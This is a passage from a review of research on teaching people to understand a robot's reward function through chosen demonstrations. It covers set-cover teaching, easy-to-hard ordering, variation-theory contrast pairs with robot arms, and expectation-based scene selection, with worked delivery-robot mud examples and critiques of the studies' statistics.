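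| Method | How it picks the alternative | Does it isolate a trade-off? |
|---|---|---|
| van der Waa and colleagues | The user's question | Only if the user happens to ask the right question |
| Amitai and colleagues | The agent's second-best action, at moments where the outcomes differ most in value | Not by design, but the reward bars separate the parts |
| Frost and colleagues | A new starting state | No, because the learner sees no paired alternative |
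| Wehner and colleagues | A search over six weighted criteria | Partly, since proximity favors similar trajectories |
| Dong and colleagues | The smallest change in actions that earns more | No, because a small change in action can affect several outcomes |

In Wehner and colleagues' method, validity conflicts with proximity. Candidate pairs with a larger difference in reward tended to be less alike, so the search has to compromise between a large difference and one that is easy to attribute. Dong and colleagues keep the actions similar, but an insulin dose acts for a long time after the injection, and a slight early change can alter everything that follows.

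Changing several of an agent's actions instead of one makes the outcomes easier to tell apart, but it also makes the cause of the difference harder to identify. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a program can hold an alternative action for a period, make the agent's behavior more aggressive or more cautious throughout, or replace its policy. It can then compare the expected reward part by part. This breakdown becomes more important as the trajectories diverge, because a learner watching two very different runs is unlikely to work out which difference mattered.

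COViz already has most of what it would need to choose cleaner comparisons. It stores an alternative for every moment of 200 drives, and the agent has a separate value for each part of its reward. A program could discard the pairs in which the chosen action gains on more than one part and show learners the rest. Amitai and colleagues' participants did best when the bar chart helped them separate the parts, which suggests that learners might need the chart less if the videos were filtered. Testing this would require a new study, preferably one that asks people to predict the car's next move on roads they have not seen.

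## Ordering demonstrations from easy to hard (2021)

The shortest lesson contains only the examples that reveal most about the reward weights, but people may not be able to follow these without seeing easier ones first. In 2021, Lee and colleagues took a method that builds the shortest lesson, added easier examples at the start, and tested the idea on 162 people.

### The shortest lesson for an ideal learner

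Brown and Niekum designed the original method, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), to teach a program that runs exact IRL. SCOT works in five steps.

1. Compute the robot's best policy. For each state and action, work out the feature totals that would follow if the robot took that action once and then returned to its policy.
2. Turn each comparison between the robot's action and another action into a half-space constraint on the weights. Together, the constraints define the behavior equivalence class (BEC) of the whole policy, rather than of one demonstration.
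3. Remove every constraint that the others already imply.
4. Run the robot from each possible starting state and record which of the remaining constraints each run reveals.
5. Choose the run that reveals the most constraints, then the run that reveals the most of those still missing, and so on until none are left.

The name comes from set cover, the computer science problem of finding the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. Choosing the run that looks best at each step doesn't always produce the smallest possible lesson, but it avoids checking every combination of runs.

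Suppose the delivery robot only meets single patches of mud. The two mud demonstrations put the mud penalty m between 2 and 4. A third run, in which the robot crosses a patch to save ten steps, would show only that m is at most 10, so SCOT discards that limit. It then needs one demonstration for each remaining limit, or just one if there is a scene in which the robot walks around one patch and crosses another.

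An earlier method by Maya Cakmak and Manuel Lopes chose demonstrations by estimating, from random samples, how much of the space of possible weights each one ruled out. Brown and Niekum compared it with SCOT on 20 random grids with eight features each. SCOT chose about 17 single-action demonstrations in about a second, and a simulated learner who studied them chose the wrong action in 0.7% of states. The sampling method took nearly three hours at its most precise setting and stopped at about eight demonstrations, and a learner who studied those chose the wrong action in 18.6% of states.

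These results depend on the teacher knowing how the learner learns. *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners* makes the same assumption when it uses the method. An exact IRL program draws every possible conclusion from a demonstration, so it gains nothing from a second one that supports only the same conclusions. Lee and colleagues doubted that people learn this way. SCOT's demonstrations tend to involve close trade-offs, which are hard to interpret. The scene with both a detour and a crossing is ideal for a program, but a person would have to infer two limits from one short video.

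### Putting easier examples first

Lee and colleagues measured how much a demonstration reveals by the size of its BEC. In one of their delivery scenes, the robot takes ten actions to deliver a package, including two to get around some mud. The learner can conclude that the delivery is worth at least ten steps and that entering the mud is at least as bad as taking two extra steps. Many combinations of weights satisfy both limits, so the BEC is large. A demonstration in a scene with a closer trade-off has a smaller BEC and so reveals more.

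They assumed that demonstrations with smaller areas are also harder to understand. Their algorithm uses the area to build a lesson of fixed length.

1. Run SCOT and reserve places for its demonstrations.
2. Compute the BEC area of every other demonstration the robot could give, and sort them by area.
3. Group them by area into twice as many clusters as there are places left. With three places to fill, this makes six clusters.
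4. Draw a random pool of candidates from every other cluster. Skipping clusters prevents two neighboring examples from revealing almost the same amount.
5. From each pool, keep the scenes that look most like the example chosen just before. Among those, choose the least cluttered, which in the delivery task means the one with the fewest mud patches.
6. Reverse the list, so that the learner starts with the largest area and finishes with SCOT's demonstrations.

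SCOT's demonstrations go last even when their areas are large, because one of them might give a single decisive limit, such as m ≤ 4. A learner who had already seen it would learn nothing from an example that showed only m ≤ 10.

For the visual rules in step 5, Lee and colleagues draw on psychological evidence that people prefer explanations with fewer causes, and that an explanation can hinder learning if it leads people to see a false pattern. For example, a learner might wrongly connect the robot's behavior to a mud patch far from its path. The program measures the similarity of two scenes by counting how many objects it would have to add or remove to make them match. Since neighboring examples come from different clusters, the robot often behaves differently in them, and a similar background should make the cause easier to spot. This resembles the use of contrasting cases in classrooms,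 but the program matches only the scenery and does not check that the two scenes differ in a single trade-off.

The same area can also measure the difficulty of a test. The smaller it is, the more precisely a learner must know the weights to predict the robot's route. For example, anyone who thinks each step lowers the reward can predict that the robot will walk straight across clear ground. The scene with three mud patches is harder, because a learner who puts the mud penalty at 2.5 instead of 3 will get it wrong. This measure gives a test the same difficulty whatever the learner already knows, and the researchers revised it in 2022.

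### Disguised grid worlds

Later studies by the same group reused much of the design of the 2021 experiments. Participants watched a simulated agent in three small grid worlds:

- In the delivery world, the agent earned 26 points for bringing a package to its destination, lost three for entering mud and lost one for each action.
- In the two-goal world, it could go to either of two goals, which were worth different amounts.
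- In the skateboard world, it earned points for reaching a goal, and each move cost less if it had picked up a skateboard.

The researchers replaced the mud, packages and skateboards with colored shapes so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew about mud. The agent could also exit immediately if the penalties for finishing the task outweighed the reward. When it did, learners could infer that the goal was worth less than the penalties for reaching it.

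Tutorials named the events that affected the agent's reward, and participants practiced the controls in a separate world with a running score. For each of the three worlds, participants then watched videos of the agent acting optimally, rated the videos, and traced the agent's best route through six layouts they had not seen. These tests, two easy, two medium and two hard, came in random order. The researchers measured the percentage of optimal answers, and participants rated their confidence in each answer.

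The researchers recruited 162 people online, 54 for the first study and 108 for the second. Every participant saw demonstrations, so the studies can compare lessons but cannot show how much any lesson taught. Someone who merely looked for a short route to the goal might have passed many of the easy tests.

For each condition, the researchers also picked three good sets from the algorithm's proposals instead of using its output directly, partly to avoid videos in which the agent exited early in the lesson.

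### More information did not mean more learning

Across both studies, participants answered 89% of the easy tests correctly, 68% of the medium ones and 36% of the hard ones. Their confidence fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.40. They therefore had some sense of when they were guessing, unlike the participants who received no explanations in Sukkerd and colleagues' study. The difficulty measure is the clearest success of the 2021 work, although tests with small areas may also have been harder because they had longer routes or more objects.

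The first study compared demonstrations with low, medium and maximum information, with SCOT supplying the maximum-information set. Each group of 18 people saw two demonstrations in the delivery and skateboard worlds and three in the two-goal world. The low-information group answered 67% of tests correctly, the medium group 65% and the SCOT group 61%. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30), but SCOT showed no sign of the advantage it should have had. Participants also rated demonstrations that contained more information as less informative.

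In the doctoral thesis *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, Lee (2024) revisits these experiments and says SCOT's demonstrations produced the poorest learning. They had the lowest average, but the data support only the weaker claim that they failed to help.

The second study tested the order of the demonstrations. Every participant saw five in each world. One group saw them from easy to hard, another saw the same ones from hard to easy, and a third saw only highly informative ones.

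| Demonstrations | Easy tests | Medium tests | Hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 89% | 69% | 34% |
| Hard to easy | 89% | 69% | About 34% |
| Only hard | 85% | 62% | 46% |

(The figure for hard tests in the hard-to-easy group follows from the study's other averages.)

The easy-to-hard group and the only-hard group both averaged about 64% over all the tests. Seeing only hard examples seems to have helped people on hard tests and hurt them slightly on the others. Each person took six hard tests, two in each world, so the average gain from 34% to 46% was less than one extra correct answer per person. That gain was barely statistically significant (p = 0.05), and the losses on easy and medium tests were not significant.

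Only the comparison between forward and backward order here changed the sequence while keeping the examples the same, and it found no difference. The only-hard group saw different examples as well as a different progression, so its results are weak evidence about order. The forward and backward comparison may also have been a weak test. Lee and colleagues describe the backward lesson as the forward one in reverse, but also describe every lesson as ending with SCOT's demonstrations. If both descriptions are accurate, only the two or three starter examples changed places.

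### Tidy scenes helped, but felt harder

In the same study, half of the participants saw scenes chosen to be simple and similar to their neighbors, and half saw scenes chosen to be cluttered and dissimilar. The simple, similar scenes made no difference on easy or medium tests, but on hard tests they raised the share of correct answers from 31% to 45% (p < 0.001). The study's evidence about order was weaker.

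The experiment varied simplicity and similarity together, so it cannot show which one helped. It also had no group with ordinary scenes, so the 14-point gap may partly reflect the harm done by deliberately cluttered examples. A designer who chose scenes without considering how they look might gain less than 14 points by tidying them.

People who saw the tidy scenes reported more mental effort and more puzzlement. Lee and colleagues attribute part of this to vague questions. When asked how much effort it took to understand the demonstrations, one participant talked about having to remember that they could quit. Memory was probably another cause, since participants could not rewatch earlier videos. When two scenes were nearly identical, some people thought they had seen the agent behave in two different ways in the same place. A learner who doesn't notice the extra mud patch will find the change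 in the robot's behavior baffling. Later studies let participants replay earlier demonstrations. Lee and colleagues also suggested showing the two scenes side by side with a border around the patch that mattered.

Both significant effects on hard tests came mainly from the skateboard world, the only one with a significant difference for either when Lee analyzed the worlds separately. There, the only-hard group answered 61% of hard tests correctly and the easy-to-hard group 39%, while scores were 62% with tidy scenes and 33% with cluttered ones. Each person's overall score was an average over the three worlds, so the gaps in the other two must have averaged about six or seven points in the same direction. The effects may therefore exist in those worlds but be too small for studies of this size to detect.

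According to Lee, the skateboard world is difficult because a learner has to plan the entire route to predict what the agent will do. The learner adds the distance to the skateboard to the distance from there to the goal, and compares that route with walking directly. Predicting how the agent will handle a patch of mud usually takes more local reasoning, which people may be able to do without much help from well-chosen examples.

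### Why the order made no difference

The simplest explanation is that people did not always find the algorithm's easy examples easy. SCOT and the area measure both use alternatives in which the robot makes one different move and then returns to its best policy. A person may instead compare the robot's route with a very different one, such as a path that avoids the mud.

Scenes in which the agent exits can look easy by the area measure but be hard for people. Suppose the ground is so muddy that delivering the package would lose more than the 26 points it earns. A person who understands the scene compares exiting with completing the delivery, and learns that the delivery earns fewer points than the route would lose. The area measure instead compares exiting with taking one step and then following the agent's policy, which would usually be to exit from the next square. These two options differ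 by one step, so the comparison shows only that steps lose points. In Lee's account, such a scene often rules out only half of the possible weights, which makes it look like a beginner's example. In pilot tests, people found these scenes hard to understand and predict. They seemed to assume that the agent would finish the task, and thought about how it would do so. The researchers removed the exit from later versions of the worlds.

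The measure also ignores what the learner has already seen. A demonstration counts as just as informative the second time it is shown as the first, so a sequence with steadily shrinking areas can still contain examples that add nothing to what the learner knows.

Even a perfect ordering might not have helped participants who copied the demonstrations instead of working out the reward. The group that saw only hard demonstrations did best on the hard tests, and the groups that saw a mix did slightly better on the easier tests. In both cases, the tests resembled demonstrations the group had watched. People would produce this pattern if they matched each new layout to one they remembered, and some participants described doing this in their comments. Such copying would be of little use in a new building. The tests used new layouts, but these came from the same small worlds as the demonstrations,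 and participants could sometimes succeed without working out the reward.

No condition in either study reached 50% on the hard tests, although an ideal learner should have been able to learn from five demonstrations everything the robot's behavior could reveal about the weights. Lee and colleagues suggest that people reason approximately because their time and memory are limited, and that the hard tests often required exact sums. They also note that many demonstrations revealed something about two weights at once, and propose teaching one weight at a time.

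A learner may also draw conclusions from the teacher's choice of examples. Brown and Niekum built a version of IRL that does this by favoring rewards under which the demonstrations look like good teaching as well as good behavior. Suppose the learner sees the robot make a two-step detour around a patch of mud. A good teacher would have shown a four-step detour if the robot were willing to make one, so the learner concludes that the robot probably would not go that far. In simulations, this version learned faster than standard IRL from examples chosen by SCOT.

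The same reasoning could mislead someone in an easy-to-hard lesson, which deliberately begins with uninformative examples. A person who assumed that the first detour marked the limit of how much mud the robot would cross would have to unlearn this later. The 2021 studies did not check whether participants thought this way. Telling them that the lesson would begin with easy cases might be enough to prevent it.

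Lee and colleagues concluded that a demonstration's difficulty depends on what the learner already expects. The same scene can be easy for someone who has just learned that mud lowers the robot's reward but surprising for someone who believes the robot will always avoid mud. They proposed choosing demonstrations that each differ slightly from what the learner currently expects, which requires the robot to keep an estimate of those expectations.

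## Paired robot demonstrations built on variation theory (2021–2023)

In their 2021 lessons, Lee and colleagues put similar-looking scenes next to each other but did not check that neighboring scenes differed in only one way. Variation theory, which explains why contrast works in the classroom, requires this single difference. A group at MIT and Harvard applied the theory to robotics, first by reviewing what other researchers had shown people and then by testing paired videos of a robot arm.

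### What earlier studies had shown people

Booth and colleagues reviewed 35 papers in which a person either learns about a robot or teaches it. They mostly chose influential work from leading conferences and left out papers on robots that tutor people in other subjects. They used two theories to analyze each paper. For the theory of analogy, they asked whether the display lined up examples to show similarities or differences, and whether it reminded people of something familiar. For variation theory, they asked whether people saw repetition, contrast (only the aspect of interest varies), generalization (that aspect stays fixed while the rest varies) or fusion (everything varies at once).

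| Kind of research | Variation people usually saw | A weakness in some of the papers |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of an agent's policy | Contrast or fusion | Videos showed each agent in different situations |
| Changing what people believe about a robot | Mostly generalization | People never saw how another policy would act |
| Teaching a robot by praising or criticizing it | Mostly fusion, because the robot changed as it learned | People had to spot the changes by watching for a long time |
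| Teaching a robot by choosing between two runs | Contrast or generalization | The two clips started and ended in different places |
| Teaching a robot by correcting it | Repetition, contrast or fusion | People saw the corrected run next to the original only at the start |

All 35 papers used some part of the two theories without mentioning them, but none followed the full sequence from repetition to fusion. Several ran into problems that the sequence might have prevented. Sequeira and Gervasio, who showed people highlights of game-playing agents, found it hard to choose the right amount of variety. Too much variety confused people about what an agent could do, and too little led them to overestimate or underestimate it.

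Most methods for comparing two agents pick the most revealing moments for each one separately, so the videos shown side by side may have little in common. A later method by Amitai and Amir instead runs both agents from the same state and shows the moments when they choose different actions.

The best direct evidence for changing one thing at a time comes from work on teaching robots. Bajcsy and colleagues let people push a robot's arm to correct its path. Updating only the feature that the push changed most helped the robot learn better than updating every feature. Booth and colleagues expect the same to hold for people learning about a robot, but Bajcsy's experiment measured only the robot's learning.

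Another reader might sort some of the review's papers differently, because the labels depend partly on which aspect is of interest. Showing one agent in several situations counts as contrast if the situations are of interest, and as generalization if the policy is. Booth and colleagues use both labels for such displays. They did not compare how much people learned from each pattern. The review shows that nobody had tried the full sequence on robots, but not whether the sequence works.

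### Advice for designers

Booth and colleagues mainly advise following the sequence on purpose. A person would watch the robot repeat a task in one place, then see several policies act in that place, then one policy act in several places, and finally a mixture. In an earlier workshop paper, *How to Understand Your Robot*, Booth, Sharma and colleagues (2021) add the qualification that people who already notice the important aspect can often go straight to generalization. Someone who knows that an arm turns its shoulder before its wrist can learn from watching it reach for different targets, while someone who has not noticed the order of the joints needs contrast first. People are more likely to need contrast first when the arm moves in ways that a human arm does not.

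People who see several policies also see behavior that is wrong for the robot in question, which studies of people and robots rarely include. In MIT News' *How to help humans understand robots* (2022), Booth said that "people also need to see negative examples to understand what the robot is not." The article also recommends that people see the robot make mistakes. A robot's own mistakes show the limits of its competence, and people who watch it only succeed or only fail tend to misjudge how capable it is. A run by a different policy shows what the robot's priorities rule out. Booth's doctoral thesis, *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment* (2024), again recommends showing such alternatives. Both kinds of example need a clear label so that the learner does not take them for the robot's best effort.

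Some of the advice concerns the expectations people already have. A delivery robot with wheels that roll in any direction can slide sideways, but if it looks like a car, pedestrians will expect it to turn like one. On an assembly line, showing workers the farthest points a robot arm can reach would make them too cautious, because the arm seldom goes there. Showing a variety of its usual positions would give them a better idea of the space it uses.

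Variation theory does not specify which aspects of a robot's behavior to vary or how to group the examples. Booth and colleagues say finding out will take considerable prototyping and experimentation.

### A trial with a robot arm

Dragan and Srinivasa's *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (2014) showed 25 people online how a robot reached for a bottle in 13 positions on a table, starting with the simplest movements. Before and after, the participants picked the movement they expected from three options in each of six situations. Their accuracy rose from 62% to 77%, where guessing would give about 33%. These movements were already fairly natural. When the researchers made the arm move its shoulder more and its wrist less, the opposite of how people reach, even twice as many examples did not make it highly predictable. Watching the robot also made people more comfortable near it, and many then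 stood closer than was safe.

Booth and colleagues noticed that this study used contrast only in the test, where participants chose between movements. Horter, Glassman and colleagues (2023) used contrast in the lesson itself in *Varying How We Teach*. They programmed a seven-jointed arm to reach for targets in three ways. One was a standard, natural-looking motion, and the other two turned one joint at a time, either from the wrist to the shoulder or from the shoulder to the wrist. Participants had to learn the wrist-first motion, which the researchers thought would be hardest to predict.

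Participants recruited online had one of three lessons:

- No teaching.
- Familiarization: 14 videos of the wrist-first motion, each from the same starting position to a different target.
- Contrast: seven of those targets, with the wrist-first and shoulder-first motions side by side and a label on the correct one. This also made 14 videos.

Within each contrasting pair, the start and the target stayed the same and only the order of the joints changed. Everyone then took the same test of six scenarios. In each scenario, they saw all three motions between the same two positions and chose the one that belonged to the robot. Two scenarios had appeared in the lessons, two had a new starting position, and two had a new target.

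| Lesson | Scenarios from the lesson | New start or target | All six scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarization | 57.1% | 50.0% | 52.4% |
| Contrast | 65.8% | 72.4% | 70.2% |

People who had no lesson chose correctly 2% of the time, far below chance, because they picked the natural motion in about 90% of their answers. Both lessons partly corrected this expectation of natural motion. The contrast lesson led to about one more correct answer out of six than the familiarization lesson, and nearly all of that gain came in the new scenarios.

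The overall difference between the two lessons was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The paper's p-values appear to come from one-sided tests, which check for a difference in only one direction, and a two-sided test would give about 0.16. The difference in the new scenarios was significant (p = 0.01), but the test seems to have counted each person twice, once for new starts and once for new targets, which would make the result look more certain than it is. The paper also reports 19 people in the familiarization group and 21 in the contrast group, but its percentages fit only if these numbers are swapped. The contrast group did better in the new scenarios than in the ones from its lesson, which is hard to explain except by chance.

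The test also favored the contrast group. Every question included the shoulder-first motion, which the contrast group had seen marked as wrong, among its three options. Someone in the familiarization group could have learned that the robot moves unnaturally, ruled out the natural motion and guessed between the other two. That person would be right half the time, which is very close to the group's actual score. The contrast group had practiced telling those two motions apart. It is unknown whether they could have rejected a motion that began with the elbow, or described the arm's path without seeing any options.

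Horter and colleagues call the study preliminary, and it is a short workshop paper with about 20 people per group. Its results are a good reason to run a larger trial but not a reliable estimate of how much contrast helps. The task also differs considerably from teaching a reward, because participants had to learn an order of joints that was the same for every target and never had to weigh one aim against another.

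### Follow-up studies in simulated driving

Later work is less favorable to contrast on its own. A thesis that extends the arm experiment, summarized in *Getting In Your Robot's Head*, tested the first three steps of variation theory with several policies for a simulated self-driving car. The combined steps improved people's predictions, especially in scenarios from the lesson. Generalization was particularly useful in unfamiliar scenarios, where it raised accuracy by 9% over familiarization. People taught with contrast had the lowest accuracy overall but trusted the car most, at 65.9%.

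The low score for contrast does not refute the theory, in which contrast prepares a learner for the later steps, but the arm experiment gives little support for teaching with contrast alone. The trust result is more worrying. Seeing a wrong behavior next to the right one may make people feel they understand the agent before they can predict it, and Dragan and Srinivasa's participants showed what misplaced trust can lead to near a real arm. The effects on trust seemed to vary with the policy, according to the summary, which does not give the number of participants.

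Horter, Booth and Gadiraju (2024), in *Helping People Predict Agent Behaviors by Operationalizing the Variation Theory of Learning*, another workshop paper, studied a robot arm that moves objects and highway driving. They found evidence that lessons based on the theory can help people identify an agent's behavior in new settings. They describe identifying behavior as an intermediate step toward predicting it. The arm experiment also fits that description, since its participants only had to recognize the right motion among three.

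### Building a contrasting pair

A designer can build a contrasting pair for a robot with a reward function by looking for the point where the robot's choice changes. Suppose the delivery robot again loses one point per step and three per patch of mud, and the learner knows the penalty for a step but not the penalty for mud, m.

1. Fix the start, the goal and the walls. Here the direct route takes six steps and the only way around takes ten.
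2. Put one patch of mud on the direct route. The robot loses 9 points by going through and would lose 10 by going around, so it goes through.
3. Add mud until the best route changes. With a second patch, going through would cost 12 points, so the robot goes around.
4. Check that nothing else has changed. The detour in the second scene should be one that the learner could already see in the first.
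5. Work out what the pair implies. The first scene shows that m is at most 4, and the second that 2m is at least 4, so m lies between 2 and 4.

The two routes differ in both mud and steps, as they must if the robot is trading one against the other. But the scenes differ only in one patch, so that patch must be why the route changed.

As in the first mud example, larger scenes narrow the range of possible m but are harder to read. If the detour adds d steps and the robot crosses k patches but not k + 1, then m lies between d/(k + 1) and d/k.

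Now suppose the designer changes two things between the scenes. The first scene is the same as before, with one patch and a detour that adds four steps. The second has two patches and a new gap in a wall, so the detour adds only two steps. The robot goes through the mud in the first scene and around it in the second, as it did in the earlier pair. But the learner cannot tell whether the extra mud or the shorter detour made the difference, and may settle on a rule based on only one of them.

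| Scene | What the robot does | Prediction of "it crosses one patch but not two" | Prediction of "it accepts two extra steps but not four" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patch, four extra steps (shown) | Goes through | Through | Through |
| Two patches, two extra steps (shown) | Goes around | Around | Around |
| One patch, two extra steps (new) | Goes around | Through (wrong) | Around |
| Two patches, four extra steps (new) | Goes around | Around | Through (wrong) |

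Both rules fit everything the learner has seen, and each fails in one of the new scenes. Even a learner who reasons perfectly about weights learns less from this pair, because the second scene now shows only that 2m is at least 2, so m could be anything from 1 to 4. A learner who settled on 1.5 would get both new scenes wrong. The cleaner pair narrows the range to between 2 and 4, and any value strictly inside that range gets all four scenes right.

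The second change can mislead people even if it does not affect the robot's reward. If a potted plant had appeared next to the corridor along with the second patch, a newcomer might decide that the robot avoids plants. Lee and colleagues' participants were partly protected from this mistake because they knew which features affected the reward, but someone who meets the robot at work may not know that.

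How the pair appears on the screen also matters. *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (2024) describes a tool for people who label examples to train a program. The tool used variation theory to generate altered examples, but users did not clearly see their benefit until the display also lined up the matching parts and made the differences visible. A robot designer could similarly draw both maps at the same size and orientation and mark the added patch.

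### Changing the scene or changing the behavior

The mud pair teaches something different from Horter and colleagues' pairs. It shows one robot taking a correct route in each of two scenes, while theirs showed two behaviors in one scene, only one of them correct.

In the scene with one patch, a designer could pair a video of the robot going through the mud with one, marked as wrong, of a robot going around it. An ideal learner gains nothing from the second video, because it has already compared the robot's route with every alternative and concluded that m is at most 4. A person may not have thought of the detour until the video shows it. But the pair doesn't limit how low m could be, so a learner might reasonably conclude that the robot isn't penalized for mud at all. The scene with two patches would have ruled that out.

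Changing the scene can produce a contrast only if some change makes the robot act differently. No choice of target would make Horter and colleagues' arm start with its shoulder, so they could show a contrast only by using another planner. Similarly, a robot whose reward penalizes stairs so heavily that it never takes them would go another way in every scene. A video of a robot on the stairs, marked as wrong, would immediately show people that it avoids them.

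A wrong behavior is useful only if learners might otherwise have expected it. Most people without a lesson expected the arm to move naturally, so hardly any of them could have had in mind the shoulder-first motion that the contrast lesson used as its wrong example. That example probably helped by drawing attention to the order of the joints. For the delivery robot, a natural choice of wrong behavior is always avoiding mud, which is a plausible first guess about any machine with wheels.

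A designer could also combine the two kinds of pair by showing both robots in both scenes. With one patch, the delivery robot goes through and the mud-avoiding robot goes around. With two patches, they take the same detour. The learner can then see that avoiding mud is sometimes right, and that the mistake is avoiding it no matter how long the detour is. This takes four videos to teach a single weight, and a person comparing all four may lose track of the one patch that matters.

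## Demonstrations chosen to contradict the learner's expectation (2022)

Showing a learner the robot's route alongside a wrong one takes two videos, but one is enough when the learner already expects the wrong route. Someone who thinks the robot will do almost anything to avoid mud expects it to take a long way around, so a video of it walking straight through the mud creates the contrast. Lee and colleagues built their 2022 teaching program on this idea. The program estimates which reward weights the learner might believe in, works out the routes the learner would then expect, and looks for scenes where the robot does something else. The researchers also meant it to correct a flaw in how standard IRL measures what a demonstration reveals.

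### Why one wrong move is not enough

Standard IRL, like SCOT, compares the robot's route only with alternatives that take one different action and then return to the robot's best policy. The delivery robot has six actions (four moves, pick up and drop), so a six-step route has 30 such alternatives. Allowing two or more wrong actions would make the number grow exponentially, and most of the added comparisons would add no new information.

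A person is unlikely to imagine the same alternatives. Suppose the direct route takes six steps through one patch of mud, and the only way around takes 12. The robot goes through the mud and loses 9 points instead of 12. A learner who has already seen it avoid a patch might think the mud penalty m is 8 points, and so expect it to take the 12-step route. Comparing that expectation with the robot's actual route shows that m is at most 6.

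Standard IRL misses this limit. After one wrong step toward the detour, the robot would lose 11 more points by finishing the detour and 10 by turning back and crossing the mud, so it turns back. This route crosses the same mud as the original and takes two more steps, so comparing them shows only that steps lose points. If the detour added only four steps, the robot would finish it after the wrong step, and standard IRL would find the limit. In this layout, standard IRL misses detours that are more than two points worse than the robot's best route. A learner whose belief is badly wrong is likely to expect such a detour.

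Lee and colleagues identify two errors that can follow. IRL can overrate a demonstration, because people consider only a few alternatives when explaining behavior, not all 30. It can also underrate one by leaving out the alternative the learner has in mind. Some of IRL's alternatives fit no sensible reward, such as a path that steps around the mud at first and walks through it later. A person with a mistaken idea of the reward would imagine a path consistent with that idea, such as one that avoids the mud all the way.

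### Choosing the next scene

The program represents the learner's beliefs as a region of possible weights. Lee and colleagues scale every set of weights to the same length, so with three features the possible weights form the surface of a sphere, and the region is a patch on that surface. The program then builds the lesson in six steps.

1. Choose a starting region. For a complete newcomer this is the whole sphere. In the study it was the half on which steps lose points, because the researchers assumed that people expect a robot to be efficient.
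2. Sample several sets of weights from the region, spread well apart. Each is one belief the learner might hold.
3. For every scene the robot could show, compute the route that each sampled belief predicts. If several routes are equally good under that belief, use the one that scores best under the true weights, which gives the learner the benefit of the doubt.
4. Compare each predicted route with the robot's real one. Each comparison gives a half-space constraint.
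5. For each scene, remove the part of the region that its constraints rule out, and measure the area left.
6. Show the scene that leaves the smallest area. Replace the old region with the reduced one, draw new samples and repeat, until no scene removes anything.

In the mud example, suppose m is the only unknown, the learner believes m lies between 2 and 12, and the program samples 2.5, 6 and 10.

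| Scene | What the robot does | Sampled beliefs that predict something else | Range of m left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patch, detour adds 4 steps | Goes through | 6 and 10 | 2 to 4 |
| One patch, detour adds 8 steps | Goes through | 10 | 2 to 8 |
| Three patches, detour adds 8 steps | Goes around | 2.5 | 2.67 to 12 |
| No mud | Goes straight | None | 2 to 12 |

The program shows the scene in the top row, which narrows the learner's range to 2 to 4. The scene with a single patch and an eight-step detour would have cut the range by 40% in the first round, but would now cut nothing. The three-patch scene would now remove a third of the remaining range, up from 7% in the first round. The 2021 ordering method would have given each scene the same rating in both rounds.

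The program can miss a useful scene if its samples leave out some of the beliefs a learner might hold. If the second round sampled 2.8, 3.2 and 3.6, all three beliefs would predict the robot's route in the three-patch scene, and the program would rate the scene as worthless, even though the route would surprise a learner who believed 2.5. Spreading out the samples makes such gaps less likely but does not rule them out.

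Lee and colleagues first measured the gain from a scene as the difference between the area before it and the area after. Lee's doctoral thesis uses the ratio instead, because the difference looked small when the learner was already sure of one weight and had just learned a lot about another. Within a single round, both measures lead to the same choice of scene, since every candidate starts from the same area. But they can give different step sizes, which matters to a designer who wants steps of a particular size.

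The program always takes the largest step available, which fits poorly with scaffolding. It also assumes that the learner has drawn every conclusion the previous scene supported. If someone doesn't understand the first video, the program keeps choosing scenes as if they had.

### Introducing the features in stages

Lee and colleagues also wanted to control how many features the learner had to think about at once, much as the tutor in the 1976 scaffolding study limited children's choices. In feature scaffolding, the program holds back any demonstration that reveals something about a hidden feature and releases it at a later stage.

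The lesson has three main stages. Each stage needs at least two visible features, because the robot's behavior reveals only their relative weights. In the 2022 version of the delivery world, the robot also gained 3.5 points for recharging its battery.

1. Hide recharging. The learner sees how many steps the robot will add to avoid mud.
2. Hide mud. The learner sees how many steps the robot will add to recharge. It accepts two extra steps but not four, so the value of recharging, r, is between 2 and 4.
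3. Hide nothing. Suppose one route crosses mud and passes the charging station, and another of the same length does neither. The robot takes the muddy route, which shows that r is at least as large as m. If the muddy route is two steps longer, the robot refuses it, so r is at most m + 2.

The program counts how often each feature appears in the constraints from all possible demonstrations and hides the rarest first. Steps appear in most comparisons, so they make a good unit for measuring the other features and stay visible longest. Within each stage, the program picks scenes using the six-step procedure above until no scene adds anything.

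The number of combinations with at least two visible features grows exponentially, from four for three features to 1,013 for ten. Lee notes this growth and leaves a more efficient method to future work.

### How hard is a test for this learner?

The 2021 measure gave a test the same difficulty for everyone. In the new measure, difficulty depends on how much of the learner's belief region overlaps with the weights that give the right answer:

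difficulty = 1 / overlap

The test is easy for a learner if most of the beliefs they might hold lead to the robot's route, even if it would be hard for someone else. The program estimates the set of correct weights by combining the constraints from one-action alternatives with those from the learner's predicted routes, since either source alone could miss some.

In this example, one learner believes that m is between 2 and 12, and another has narrowed it to between 2 and 4. The table gives the share of each learner's beliefs that would produce the right answer.

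| Test | Learner who believes 2 to 12 | Learner who believes 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Three patches, detour adds 8 steps (robot goes around) | 93% | 67% |
| Three patches, detour adds 10 steps (robot goes through) | 13% | 67% |

The less informed learner finds the eight-step test easier because almost any overestimate of the mud penalty gives the right answer, so a correct answer from that person reveals little. The ten-step test separates the two learners much better.

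### What the study compared

In the workshop paper *Counterfactual Examples for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) set out their predictions before running the experiment. They expected the new measure to predict which tests people would find hard. They also expected expectation-based demonstrations and feature scaffolding to each improve test scores, and the two together to work best.

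In the user study, 216 people recruited online were assigned to four lessons, 54 to each. The program chose demonstrations either from the learner's likely expectations or by the 2021 method, each with and without feature scaffolding. Every lesson used uncluttered scenes, each similar to the ones before and after it. Within each world, all four lessons had the same number of demonstrations and would have taught an ideal learner the same amount. Any difference in scores should therefore come from which demonstrations people saw and in what order.

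Without feature scaffolding, the expectation-based program would have finished early in two of the three worlds. To match the number of demonstrations there, the researchers had it choose scenes with 70% of the maximum gain, so its steps were smaller than the unmodified algorithm would have taken.

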